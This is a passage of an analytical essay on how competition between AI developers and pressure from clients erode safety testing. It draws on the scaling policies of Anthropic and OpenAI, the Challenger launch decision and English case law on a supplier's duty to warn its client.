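A model meets the demanding threshold for "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research seems to be doubling the pace of progress and likely to speed it up further.

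The commitment that applies when Anthropic has a clear lead resembles the race model, in which the leader's caution grows with its lead. The promise to match careful competitors is closer to the experiment's strategy of starting safe and copying the rival. The appendix has no commitment to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, where the race model predicts the least care. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and clarified in April that it remains free to do so, but this is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

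The two commitments to delay also require clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. When the evidence is unclear, neither commitment applies.

The change was less abrupt than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that gives personal views and not Anthropic's, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The post acknowledges that readers could easily think the old policy was binding.

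A reasonable argument for the rewrite is that a promise a company would abandon under pressure gives false reassurance. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The case against it is that the old commitment gave employees and outsiders a clear standard to hold the company to. It might also have encouraged rivals to slow down, since they would have had less reason to fear that Anthropic would race ahead. The effects may reach beyond Anthropic, since frameworks of this kind have, according to GovAI, served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

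OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards its most capable models need. The April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin.

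Under the exception, OpenAI's safeguards stayed in force unless the company established that a rival had changed the situation. Anthropic's appendix places the burden of proof differently, because its commitments to delay apply only once Anthropic has established certain facts about its rivals. Each company judges for itself whether its conditions have been met.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days for some models, under pressure to stay ahead of competitors. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with a later model, o3. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

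Automation could well explain part of the reduction, and shorter tests are not always worse. But some problems take outside testers weeks to find, because the testers first have to learn how a model behaves. An application vendor that builds on the model will inherit any problems the developer missed, usually without knowing how long the developer tested it.

### Marginal and total risk

Both companies' policies use a distinction between total risk, which is all the harm that might come from a release, and marginal risk, which is only what the release adds to the danger that rivals' products already pose.

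Suppose two developers have each released a model that could help someone build a weapon, and there is a 5% chance that an attacker will use one of them to do it. If only one developer withdraws its model, the attacker can use the other, and the risk is still 5%. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its own marginal risk is zero, even though the risk would disappear if both withdrew their models.

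Marginal risk, the risk a developer's own decision would add, is the right measure for making that decision but a poor measure of whether the industry is safe. It becomes an excuse if every developer relies on it. Anthropic's policy is meant to guard against this. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic partly relies on its marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and protections compare with competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Anthropic also commits to saying so when it thinks a model poses significant total risk.

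The argument works only for harms that one product can cause in place of another. If the hospital's assistant tells a patient with chest pain to wait, the harm is no smaller because a different hospital uses a worse assistant. Whether a rival would sell the same hospital something worse is a separate question. For most application vendors, the marginal risk of their product is therefore close to its total risk, minus the harm that the client's staff or existing system would have caused anyway.

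### Do careless developers set the pace?

Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment to pause is the most important argument for keeping up with rivals. Written out in full, it goes something like this:

1. If a careful developer slows down, its rivals will carry on.
2. Some of those rivals are careless, and close enough to take the lead.
3. A developer that falls behind loses much of its power to make the industry safer.
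4. By keeping pace, a careful developer prevents more harm than it adds.
5. So a careful developer should keep pace.

When one developer slows down, its rivals may not carry on as before. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work during 2026, and at the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed training. Nothing shows that one company's restraint caused the other's, and both may have been reacting to the same alarming results. Still, two leading competitors slowed some of their work within a few months of each other without a law requiring it. They have not shown that such restraint lasts once a third developer catches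 up.

A developer can slow down without losing its lead to careless rivals if they are far enough behind. A developer six months ahead can spend two more months on testing and still release first. The risk of careless rivals taking the lead is a reason for that developer to stay ahead, but not to skip a test that would use up only part of its lead. This argument also relies on each company's judgement of who is careless, and a company under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to judge itself favourably.

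Amodei admits that a developer that is ahead also speeds up the rest of the field. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes as thezvi, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races to build more powerful AI so that it can set an example, it leads others to race as well. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he does not think the example justifies the extra speed.

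More evidence supports the claim about influence, though most of it comes from Anthropic. Amodei calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company push others to match them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, a careful developer that falls behind loses only some of its influence.

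Nobody can reliably compare the harm an AI developer prevents with the harm it adds. The added harm includes any caused by its own models and any that results from pushing other developers to move faster. Estimating the harm prevented requires guessing what rivals would have done without its example. A company whose revenue depends on the answer is badly placed to make that estimate, and review by its own board only partly solves the problem.

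The argument is a good reason not to rely on one company stopping alone, but it doesn't justify every company going at full speed. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, yet he had already called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He now wants legislation covering testing, outside evaluators and the pace of development. OpenAI also argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, and it wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at agreed thresholds before they go further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary.

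OpenAI has decided to publish how well its models predict text, and how this has changed over time, to help establish a common measure of progress. In the race model, if each developer still chooses its precautions alone, such information makes disaster more likely than if nobody knew how far any developer had progressed. But developers that agree on a threshold need a measure of this kind to check whether the others are keeping to it. Armstrong and colleagues recognised that secrecy can reduce the danger in some races but also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement requires.

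## Pressure from the client

A client pays for the vendor's work, decides whether to accept it and can take the next contract elsewhere. Client pressure is usually more specific than competitive pressure, because a rival can make a vendor hurry but only the client can ask it to drop a particular test. It concerns one date, test or safeguard, and comes from someone the vendor may speak to every week. The vendor can also excuse a shortcut by saying that the client asked for it.

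The two kinds of pressure often occur together, since clients have rivals too. Dunham (2026), in *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's*, interviewed Anna Tavis, a professor of human capital management at New York University. Tavis describes employers that buy AI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of trap as the race between developers. For one company to freeze deployment alone, she says, "is basically surrender". A hospital group that expects a neighbouring group to offer instant replies may press its vendor to launch by a set date. The vendor can't talk the neighbouring group out of racing, but it can tell its own client about the 24 patients a month, which may change the client's mind.

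### The forms it takes

A launch date fixed in the contract puts pressure on the provider if bad test results arrive after the hospital has announced the service and moved its nurses to other work. If building the system takes longer than planned, the provider usually has less time to test it, because testing comes last.

A specification can also omit testing. Suppose the hospital asks for bids on an assistant that answers 40,000 messages a month within a minute, and says nothing about missed emergencies. A vendor that includes three weeks of testing on real messages will charge more than one that doesn't, even though the two bids appear to offer the same product.

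Some clients withhold information about what they will do with the system. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports an interview with an engineer whose team often used computer vision to automate quality control. One potential client described its project as "object tracking". In the client's videos, she saw garment workers on shifts from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and she worried that the system would report people taking a break as doing nothing. By her account, nobody on her team wanted to work on the project, but they never openly refused and instead gave it low priority until the client went away.

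The hospital's refusal to pay for a nurse is another form of client pressure. The hospital may accept that the safeguard is a good idea and still not provide the person needed to make it work.

All of these pressures are backed by the possibility that the client will switch supplier, which it rarely needs to mention. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees did not want to raise ethics with every customer because "there is already a lot of customers that we are losing". If the hospital group is one of four equal customers, losing it costs the vendor a quarter of its revenue. A large enough client can also pressure a model developer, as the Pentagon did when it demanded that Anthropic drop limits on military use.

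### Why clients misjudge how much safety they need

Economists call a product or service a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. Car repair is a standard example. A mechanic tells a driver that the gearbox needs replacing. The driver pays, the car works, and the driver never learns whether a cheaper repair would have been enough.

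Safety testing has the same problem, and it is worse in one way. Missed emergencies are so hard to trace to the assistant that a hospital may never find out it bought too little testing, whereas a driver who buys too small a repair finds out when the car breaks down.

The seller of a credence good both diagnoses the problem and sells the cure, so it can profit by recommending too much. The hospital has some reason to suspect this when the vendor says the launch needs four more weeks, because the vendor may also bill for them and the hospital can't easily tell an honest warning from padding. If the price is fixed, the vendor has the opposite incentive and may recommend too little.

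A second opinion helps a client that wants to know the answer, but it does harm if the client keeps asking until someone agrees with it. Suppose the nurse check really is necessary, but each honest and competent vendor has a 20% chance of concluding that it isn't. If a hospital asks five vendors, who judge independently, and hires whichever gives the most convenient answer, its chance of getting the wrong answer rises from 20% to about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). This can happen without any vendor lying, and the vendors that gave the right answer lose the contract.

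Vendors may be less frank next time. If they soften their advice until each has a 40% chance of calling the check unnecessary, a hospital that asks five of them will hear the answer it wants from at least one 92% of the time. Auditors face similar pressure when the company they audit chooses and pays them.

A separate adviser who won't get the contract to build the system has no motive to pad the bill. But the hospital could still look for an adviser who will give the opinion it wants. To prevent that, it could choose its adviser before anyone has given an opinion, and show its board every opinion it obtains.

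### Deadlines and hidden shortcuts

Clients also lack information because the people building the system hide problems. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) gives an example from a manufacturing company. Developers installing software in a new plant were running late, so they took a shortcut. They knew it would eventually crash the system, but that by then their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

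The example comes from Robert Austin of Harvard Business School. Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, treats the matter as an agency problem, in which one person relies on another whose actions he or she can't fully observe. Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, set out the model as a game and ran the first experiments on it. Its rules are:

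- Two developers report to one manager. Each has a probability *p* of getting an unrealistic deadline, meaning one that leaves too little time for good work.
- Each developer knows only whether his or her own deadline is realistic. The manager can't detect shortcuts.
- A developer with an unrealistic deadline can report a delay and do the work properly, or take a shortcut and deliver on time.
- Reporting a delay brings a career penalty, *C*, but only if the other developer delivers on time.
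- Shortcuts damage the company's reputation. This costs each developer *Q*₁ if one of them takes a shortcut and a larger amount, *Q*₂, if both do. *C* is larger than either.

Suppose one developer always reports delays, and the other has an unrealistic deadline. The second developer suffers the career penalty for reporting it only if the first developer's deadline was realistic, which has probability 1 − *p*. The expected loss from honesty is therefore (1 − *p*)*C*, while the loss from a shortcut is *Q*₁. Honesty is at least as good as a shortcut when *p* is at least 1 − *Q*₁/*C*.

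With *C* = 4 and *Q*₁ = 2, the threshold is 0.5. If 40% of deadlines are unrealistic, the developer loses 2.4 by being honest and 2 by taking a shortcut, so he takes the shortcut. At 60%, he loses only 1.6 by being honest. Austin's surprising result is that tighter deadlines lead to more shortcuts up to the threshold and to none beyond it, because being late is less of a disgrace when most people are late.

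Adding slack to a schedule, the usual remedy, therefore doesn't always protect quality. Austin advises managers to plan around realistic estimates but give developers tighter deadlines that few people regularly meet.

The result depends on the developers trusting each other. If one takes shortcuts, the other does better by taking them too, however common unrealistic deadlines are. Austin assumes that above the threshold they will settle on honesty, because it leaves both better off.

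Basten and colleagues tested the model on students in a software course. In one experiment, 48 students simply chose between reporting a delay and taking a shortcut. In the other, 124 students also did small web programming tasks. The penalties put the threshold at 50% in both. The last column below divides the number of shortcuts by all the tasks, including those with realistic deadlines:

| Experiment | Unrealistic deadlines | Students who reported the delay when they faced one | Shortcuts per 100 tasks |
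|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 25% | 30 |
| Choices only | 60% | 58% | 25 |
| Choices only | 75% | 56% | 33 |
| Choices only | 90% | 79% | 19 |
| Programming | 40% | 43% | 26 |
| Programming | 50% | 55% | 24 |
| Programming | 70% | 63% | 27 |
| Programming | 90% | 60% | 36 |

Basten and colleagues conclude that the results broadly support Austin, because students facing an unrealistic deadline were more honest when such deadlines were common. But anyone who relies on the software cares about the total number of shortcuts, which in the programming experiment was highest under the tightest deadlines. Students in that group took shortcuts on a smaller share of their unrealistic deadlines, but they faced twice as many of them as the 40% group did.

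The other experiment's results fit the theory better. By its second half, students in the 90% group had almost stopped taking shortcuts, so people may need time to learn that honesty is safe. Both experiments were small, though, and the trend in the programming experiment was not statistically significant when the researchers compared pairs of students instead of individual decisions.

The same reasoning can apply to two vendors that want future business from one client. But the threshold depends on how much of the damage the vendors bear. If most of the harm falls on patients and *Q*₁ drops from 2 to 0.2, the threshold rises from 50% to 95%. Impossible deadlines would then be a very bad way to make the hospital's vendor honest. The hospital could use Austin's point about embarrassment more safely by having every vendor report its unfinished tests each week, so a vendor with bad news doesn't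 stand out.

### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket had failed to hold back hot gas. Morton Thiokol made the boosters for its client, NASA, whose Marshall Space Flight Center managed the booster project.

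The seals were rubber O-rings, which have to move into place quickly as the rocket ignites. Cold makes them hard and slow to move. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared it to trying to fill a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight were at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985, and engineers saw the worst leakage past a main seal on that flight. The forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

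Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns to NASA by telephone the evening before the launch. Bob Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, gave their recommendation not to launch below 53°F. Their evidence had a weakness, because gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

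George Hardy, a deputy director at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said the recommendation appalled him, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. He also objected to Thiokol proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. Press accounts quoted him as asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Commission that he might have used some of those words, but that they were quoted out of context.

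Joe Kilminster, who managed the booster programme at Thiokol, then asked for five minutes to confer privately, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the danger again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said management had to make the decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching at any point.

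At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it.

The people with authority over the launch never heard about Thiokol's objections. Mulloy spoke to the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, later that night about rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials testified that they had not known of the objections.

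The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, and against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them upwards, and found that NASA had compromised safety by waiving launch constraints. After seal damage on an earlier flight, Mulloy's office placed a constraint on later launches in July 1985, which he then waived for six flights in a row.

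The burden of proof changed on the night of the call, although the testimony records no threat from NASA to take the contract away. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show it was ready to fly, but that this time "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol couldn't prove that, because the boosters had survived every earlier flight. The hospital's vendor could lose the same argument, because its tests haven't proved the assistant worse than the staff.

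Client pressure doesn't fully explain the decision. Mason testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to his thinking, and Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. Thiokol had also weakened its own position by certifying the boosters as ready on 9 January without mentioning the O-rings. According to the Commission's history of the joint, it had refused to accept early tests that pointed to a serious design flaw. A supplier that has vouched for a part for years will have trouble rejecting it in one evening. Still, Hardy had said that he would not overrule Thiokol, so the company could probably have stopped the launch just by repeating its advice.

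### What AI developers report

Thiokol's engineers knew exactly what their seals were for, but people who build parts of AI systems often know much less about where their work ends up. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 of them, from companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought dealing with it was somebody else's job.

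Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that each team can work without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also lets people treat the consequences as another team's responsibility. An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing components did not take full responsibility for the framework he used, because others had written it. He also did not think it was his job to deal with bias in the output, since "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead at a company serving defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers for him.

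This division of labour makes client pressure harder to resist. At the hospital's vendor, the salesperson who hears the request to drop the nurse check may not know what the tests found. The engineer who measured 12 errors in 1,000 may hear about the request only after the company has agreed to it. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees learned from an executive announcement that his company had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have been involved.

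The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, and the researchers found participants partly through their own contacts. But studies from other years give similar accounts. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers wanted to prevent harm but passed the main responsibility to users, and tended to think about that responsibility in terms of money, customer relations and the law. One who worked on healthcare AI felt directly responsible for some users' well-being, which suggests that developers feel more responsible when they know who might get hurt. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment, where each company can plausibly blame another.

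*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence, reviewing 161 studies of people working in the industry. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible AI work, such as testing for bias or documenting a system's limits, a lower priority than other AI development. The review also finds progress since 2023, with more companies having specialised staff, regular fairness tests and standard documentation.

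Participants in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) said they often "move fast and scale" to meet business goals, even when this conflicts with their ideals of fairness. The paper attributes this to "bounded ethical rationality", a narrowing of moral reasoning under deadlines, funding expectations and performance targets.

These studies are good evidence of how practitioners experience their work, but weaker evidence of how many safeguards teams drop to meet a deadline. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. It is also hard to tell how much of the pressure comes from clients, because a developer who blames the deadline may mean a client's launch date, a manager's target or a rival's next release.

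### What public documents can prove

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares whole companies (Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft) instead of individual workers. Frimpong defines ethics suppression as a company keeping its ethics principles, reviewers and committees while they lose their influence over decisions. It differs from ethics washing, where a company adopts ethical language mainly for show. Under ethics suppression, reviewers may have too little time, or may be able to advise on a launch but not delay it. Responsibility may also be spread across so many departments that it is unclear who has the final say.

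Frimpong finds this pattern in all four companies and links it to competition between developers. A similar process could occur at a vendor whose safety lead formally has a veto but can't use it whenever an important client applies pressure, though the study doesn't test this.

Its evidence is public material, including company policies, executives' statements, journalism and academic work, which a single researcher read and coded. Such sources can show that a company published a principle, dismissed a researcher or reorganised a team, but they rarely show why. Frimpong acknowledges that these sources give no access to confidential discussions, and that another researcher might have emphasised different events.

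The choice of companies is a more serious problem. Frimpong selected companies that faced strong competition and also had documented controversies or disputes over AI, so finding both in every case is weak evidence about whether one caused the other. To test that, the study would have needed to include some companies with strong competition and no controversy, and some with little competition. Frimpong found less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft, but still took the case to show that mature governance can weaken under pressure. It is hard to see what the company could have done that would have counted against the theory.

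The Rogers Commission had much better evidence. Thiokol's charts, the signed fax and testimony from both ends of the telephone call allowed it to trace how one piece of advice changed over a single evening. Even so, *Challenger* shows that a supplier can give way like this to a client, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Clients that ask for more safety

Clients sometimes also push for more responsible AI. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which German practitioners said client demands were one reason their companies had set formal requirements for explaining a model's decisions. They also report that leading firms have included responsible AI criteria in their procurement rules. Some of Widder and Nafus's interviewees thought that a reputation for responsible AI would help win customers.

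Other clients limit their use of AI. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) found that ethical concerns were among the barriers that led such organisations to restrict or exclude particular uses. Tavis wants ordinary employers to be stricter too. She says that when something goes wrong, "To say the vendor did it is not going to work," so she recommends that each employer have a dedicated body to vet vendors and question them about their governance.

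Clients don't always want less safety, and the people within a client organization rarely all agree. The hospital's executives may want the launch while its doctors want the nurse. Deng and colleagues describe medical experts who worried that speed to market and profit conflicted with standards of patient care.

But procurement rules run into the credence problem again, because a client can demand safety without being able to recognise it. A hospital can get evidence its own doctors can judge by requiring every vendor to run its assistant on 500 of the hospital's past messages, including known emergencies, and hand over every mistake. A rule that vendors must have a responsible AI policy only gets it a document. Deng and colleagues found this weaker kind of rule in fields such as finance and healthcare, where organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided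 the support or expertise to carry it out. Even a good rule does little if the executive who wants the launch can set it aside, as Mulloy did with the constraint on the booster joint.

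## The duty to warn the client

A hospital can demand a list of the vendor's mistakes only if it knows to ask for one, and many clients don't. A duty to warn makes it the provider's job to raise the matter. It is an obligation, legal or ethical, to tell someone about a danger they may not know of. A vendor that accepts the duty still has to work out what it involves:

| Part of the duty | What the vendor has to settle | In the hospital case |
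|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Does it have to warn only of dangers it knows about, or also of those it should have found? | It measured 12 errors in 1,000, and might have found more by testing on real messages |
| Content | How much detail does the client need? | The error rate, what that means for patients, and what would reduce it |
| Recipient | Who has to hear it? | Someone with the power to delay the launch |
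| Timing | How early? | Before the hospital moves its nurses to other work |
| Force | What if the client brushes it aside? | A second warning, in writing, to someone more senior |
| Duration | Does the duty end at launch? | A new warning if live results are worse than the tests |

### Why a provider owes a warning

The provider's greater knowledge is the most obvious reason for a duty to warn, but it can't be enough by itself. The vendor has seen its assistant tell urgent patients to wait, and the hospital hasn't. Suppose a rival that lost the contract found the same fault while testing a similar assistant. Few people would say that the rival owes the hospital a test report, even if sending one would be decent. The vendor's duty also has to cover dangers that a competent provider would have found, because a duty limited to known dangers would reward a vendor for skipping the tests that might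 reveal them.

The vendor differs from its rival because the hospital relies on the vendor. The hospital pays the vendor partly for its judgement, and probably looks less hard for faults because it assumes the vendor would mention them. The vendor's silence, unlike the rival's, therefore misleads the hospital. But a client can say that it isn't relying on the vendor. It may have its own AI team, or sign a contract stating that it has made its own assessment. If only the client's money is at stake, the vendor then seems to have no duty to warn it. A retailer, for example, can choose not to hear about the faults in a stock-ordering system it buys.

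A hospital can't choose to go without the information on behalf of its patients, who never agreed to this and are the ones who get hurt. Because others could be harmed, the vendor still has a duty to warn a client that says it needs no advice. This alone doesn't explain why the vendor should warn the hospital instead of the patients. The practical reason is that the hospital can add a nurse or delay the launch, while a patient can do little except stop using the assistant. That reason no longer holds if the hospital hears the warning and does nothing.

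A client's expertise makes a warning unnecessary only if it covers the particular danger. Providers sometimes object that the client is the expert, and the hospital's doctors do know far more about chest pain than the vendor. The vendor doesn't need to explain heart attacks to them. But they don't know how often the assistant misreads a message about a heart attack, so they still need a warning about that.

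### The subcontractor that didn't protest enough

English judges have worked out much of the law on this subject in building disputes. The leading case, *Plant Construction v Clive Adams*, began at a Ford research centre in Essex. Ford had hired Plant to install two engine mounts in pits, and Plant subcontracted the work below ground to JMH. JMH had to remove the concrete base under one of the steel columns that held up the roof. Ford's engineer told JMH to support the roof with four props.

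According to isurv's *Plant Construction plc v Clive Adams Associates*, the separate consulting engineers and JMH's own site agent both said at the time that four props were not enough to support the roof, but JMH followed its instructions anyway. Building's *Contractors have a duty to point out any unsafe design flaws they find* reports that the roof collapsed one night in heavy rain. Nobody was there, but Plant had to pay Ford damages and sued JMH to recover them.

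The trial judge, John Hicks, held JMH liable for 20% of the recoverable damages because it had raised its doubts without doing enough about them. He held it liable even though he found that its contract obliged it to follow Ford's instructions, so it was not responsible for the design.

JMH appealed, but lost on the main point in December 1999. The Court of Appeal held that a contractor must normally show the skill and care of an ordinarily competent contractor. According to the law firm CMS, the judges found an "overwhelming case" that this standard includes a duty to warn when an experienced contractor sees that a design is obviously dangerous. Lord Justice May said JMH "could have protested more vigorously".

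The appeal judges sent the case back to Hicks to decide what a stronger protest would have achieved. He found that either someone would have produced a safe design or JMH would have refused to carry out the unsafe one. SCL's *Is There a Duty to Warn?* (2003), written for computer lawyers, says JMH should have warned more and more loudly, taken the matter up the management chain and, in the end, refused.

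The hospital's vendor could easily make JMH's mistake. Its project manager might mention in a meeting that a nurse check would be advisable, the hospital might say it has no money for one, and the vendor might then build what the hospital asked for. After *Plant*, a mild objection followed by obedience is a poor defence when lives are at risk. The vendor's position is less clear-cut than JMH's in one respect, because the props were plainly inadequate, whereas the tests haven't shown for certain that the assistant is worse than the hospital's staff. The Court of Appeal also did not decide what a contractor owes if it should have noticed a danger but didn't, or if a defect threatens nobody's safety.

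### From roof props to software

Before *Plant*, English judges had disagreed about whether builders owed any such duty. John Newey, a judge who heard several of these cases in the 1980s, thought it would be "absurd" for a builder to carry on with a design it believed wouldn't work. Another judge, in a case about a warehouse for Oxford University Press, rejected the duty because the client had hired expert architects and so wasn't relying on the builder. The Court of Appeal noticed that some of the cases where builders were liable involved physical danger, while those where they weren't liable apparently didn't.

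Advisers on computer systems had meanwhile faced the same problem. Stephenson Blake, a manufacturer, hired consultants to help it choose an accounting system, but the system worked so badly that the company scrapped it. *Duty to Advise and Warn* (Ahmed, 1999) describes the ruling, also by Judge Hicks. If the consultants couldn't recommend a system that met the specification, they had to warn the client plainly and explain the likely consequences. When the consultants argued that the client had limited the budget, Hicks answered that it was their job to say whether the budget endangered what the client wanted. He also found that the client could rely on them fully, even though some of its staff had used computers on a small scale.

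This may be the most useful English case for the hospital's vendor. The hospital's refusal to pay for a nurse doesn't reduce what the vendor has to tell it. The vendor should also warn the hospital that the refusal raises the expected number of missed messages from 4 a month to 24.

A later judge, John Toulmin, went further in *Anglo Group v Winther Brown* (2000), holding that any contract for a standard computer system contains certain unwritten terms. The buyer must make its special needs clear, the supplier must say whether it can meet them and set out the options if it can't, and the two must work together on problems. Pinsent Masons, in *Anglo Group Plc v Winther Brown & Co Limited*, finds it surprising that he added these terms to a contract that already had similar ones. Douglas and Pilling (2001), in *Implied Terms in Computer Contracts*, point out that he scarcely used his own list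 to decide the dispute. The terms sensibly describe how a software project should run, but they are a weak basis for a lawsuit.

In *J Murphy & Sons v Johnston Precast* (2008), the court considered how long the duty lasts. Johnston supplied plastic pipes for a water tunnel in London. It learned only after the contract was made that Murphy's tunnel would be filled with foam concrete, and one of the pipes later burst. Mr Justice Coulson thought it would be absurd if a supplier could keep quiet about a danger just because it had found out after signing. He held that a specialist supplier must warn of problems it knows about or ought reasonably to know about, which covers one of the questions left open in *Plant*.

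SCL's *Severability Latest and an Implied Duty to Warn* (2009) notes that Coulson reached this view despite a clause under which the customer was to rely on its own skill and judgement. But Johnston won because it had no reason to suspect foam concrete. Coulson's remarks on the duty are therefore arguably not binding on later judges.

Like Johnston, AI providers often argue that they can't foresee everything a client will do. English judges accept this defence up to a point. In *Aurum v Avonforce* (2000), a subcontractor strengthened the foundations around a basement, and the main contractor then dug there without supporting them from the side. CMS explains that the subcontractor had no duty to warn because it didn't know how the main contractor would dig and had no reason to expect carelessness.

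PNBA's *Goldswain v Beltec Limited*, a case note from an association of negligence barristers, describes a similar result in 2015. An engineer charged £200 to inspect the first section of a cellar conversion. He told the builder to redo it and explained the drawings. The builder then left out essential supports, and the house broke apart. Mr Justice Akenhead accepted that a professional may have to warn of a danger he should have recognised. But the house was in no danger when the engineer saw it, and the mere possibility that a builder will later do bad work is unlikely to create a duty to warn.

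On this approach, a company that sells a general messaging tool needn't warn every buyer that the tool might misread chest pain. If it learns that a hospital will use the tool to decide which patients can wait, it must warn the hospital, even if the contract is already signed. The vendor in the hospital case built its assistant for that purpose, so it can't say the use was unforeseeable.

### How specific the warning must be

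On 15 August 2001, gas exploded in the boiler house of a BHS department store on Oxford Street in London. It had leaked from a booster, a machine that raises gas pressure, after a loose fan broke up inside and cracked the casing. The building's owner had no contract with the booster's manufacturer, Nu-Way, but sued it for negligence. In *Coal Pension Properties Ltd v Nu-Way Ltd*, Mr Justice Simon (2009) had to decide what Nu-Way should have said and to whom.

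Nu-Way knew of three broken casings by the summer of 1998. An internal memo warned that "further failures must be expected" and that most boosters in use still had the older, weaker casing. A draft report called such failures probably the most serious in the heating industry, but the final version omitted that passage. Nu-Way strengthened its new boosters and sent out notices on fitting and maintaining them, but none of the notices addressed the particular risk to the older boosters.

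Simon held that this was too general, and wrote the two-sentence warning he thought Nu-Way should have sent. In it, he said that the casings of boosters made before February 1998 might fail without proper maintenance, and that inspecting and maintaining them was particularly important. He didn't require Nu-Way to recall the old boosters. He also didn't require the words "catastrophic failure", which the owner's barrister had proposed, because they might have caused undue alarm.

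The owner still lost, because Simon was not satisfied that anyone would have acted on a better warning. BHS had left maintenance to its contractors and supervised them badly. In England, a claimant can recover substantial damages for a failure to warn only by showing that the warning would have prevented the loss. The objection that the client would have ignored the warning is therefore a serious one in court. Fenwick Elliott's *Cleightonhills v Bembridge Marine Ltd & Others* describes another case in which a judge doubted that a warning would have changed anything, because someone had raised a problem with a handrail and nobody had fixed it.

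The claim that the client wouldn't have listened is much weaker as an ethical excuse. Vendors have a motive to believe it, because silence saves them an awkward conversation, and they may be wrong. NASA's George Hardy said before the *Challenger* launch that he would not fly against the contractor's advice. And once a hospital executive has read the figures, they have to decide whether to accept 24 errors a month.

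In *Cleightonhills*, Akenhead also considered people outside the contract. According to Designing Buildings' *Duty to warn in construction*, he said that someone who knows of a potential danger to human beings and fails to warn of it may breach a duty of care to them, and he stressed the word "may". The hospital's patients might therefore have a claim against the vendor, even though they bought nothing from it.

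### The French duty to advise

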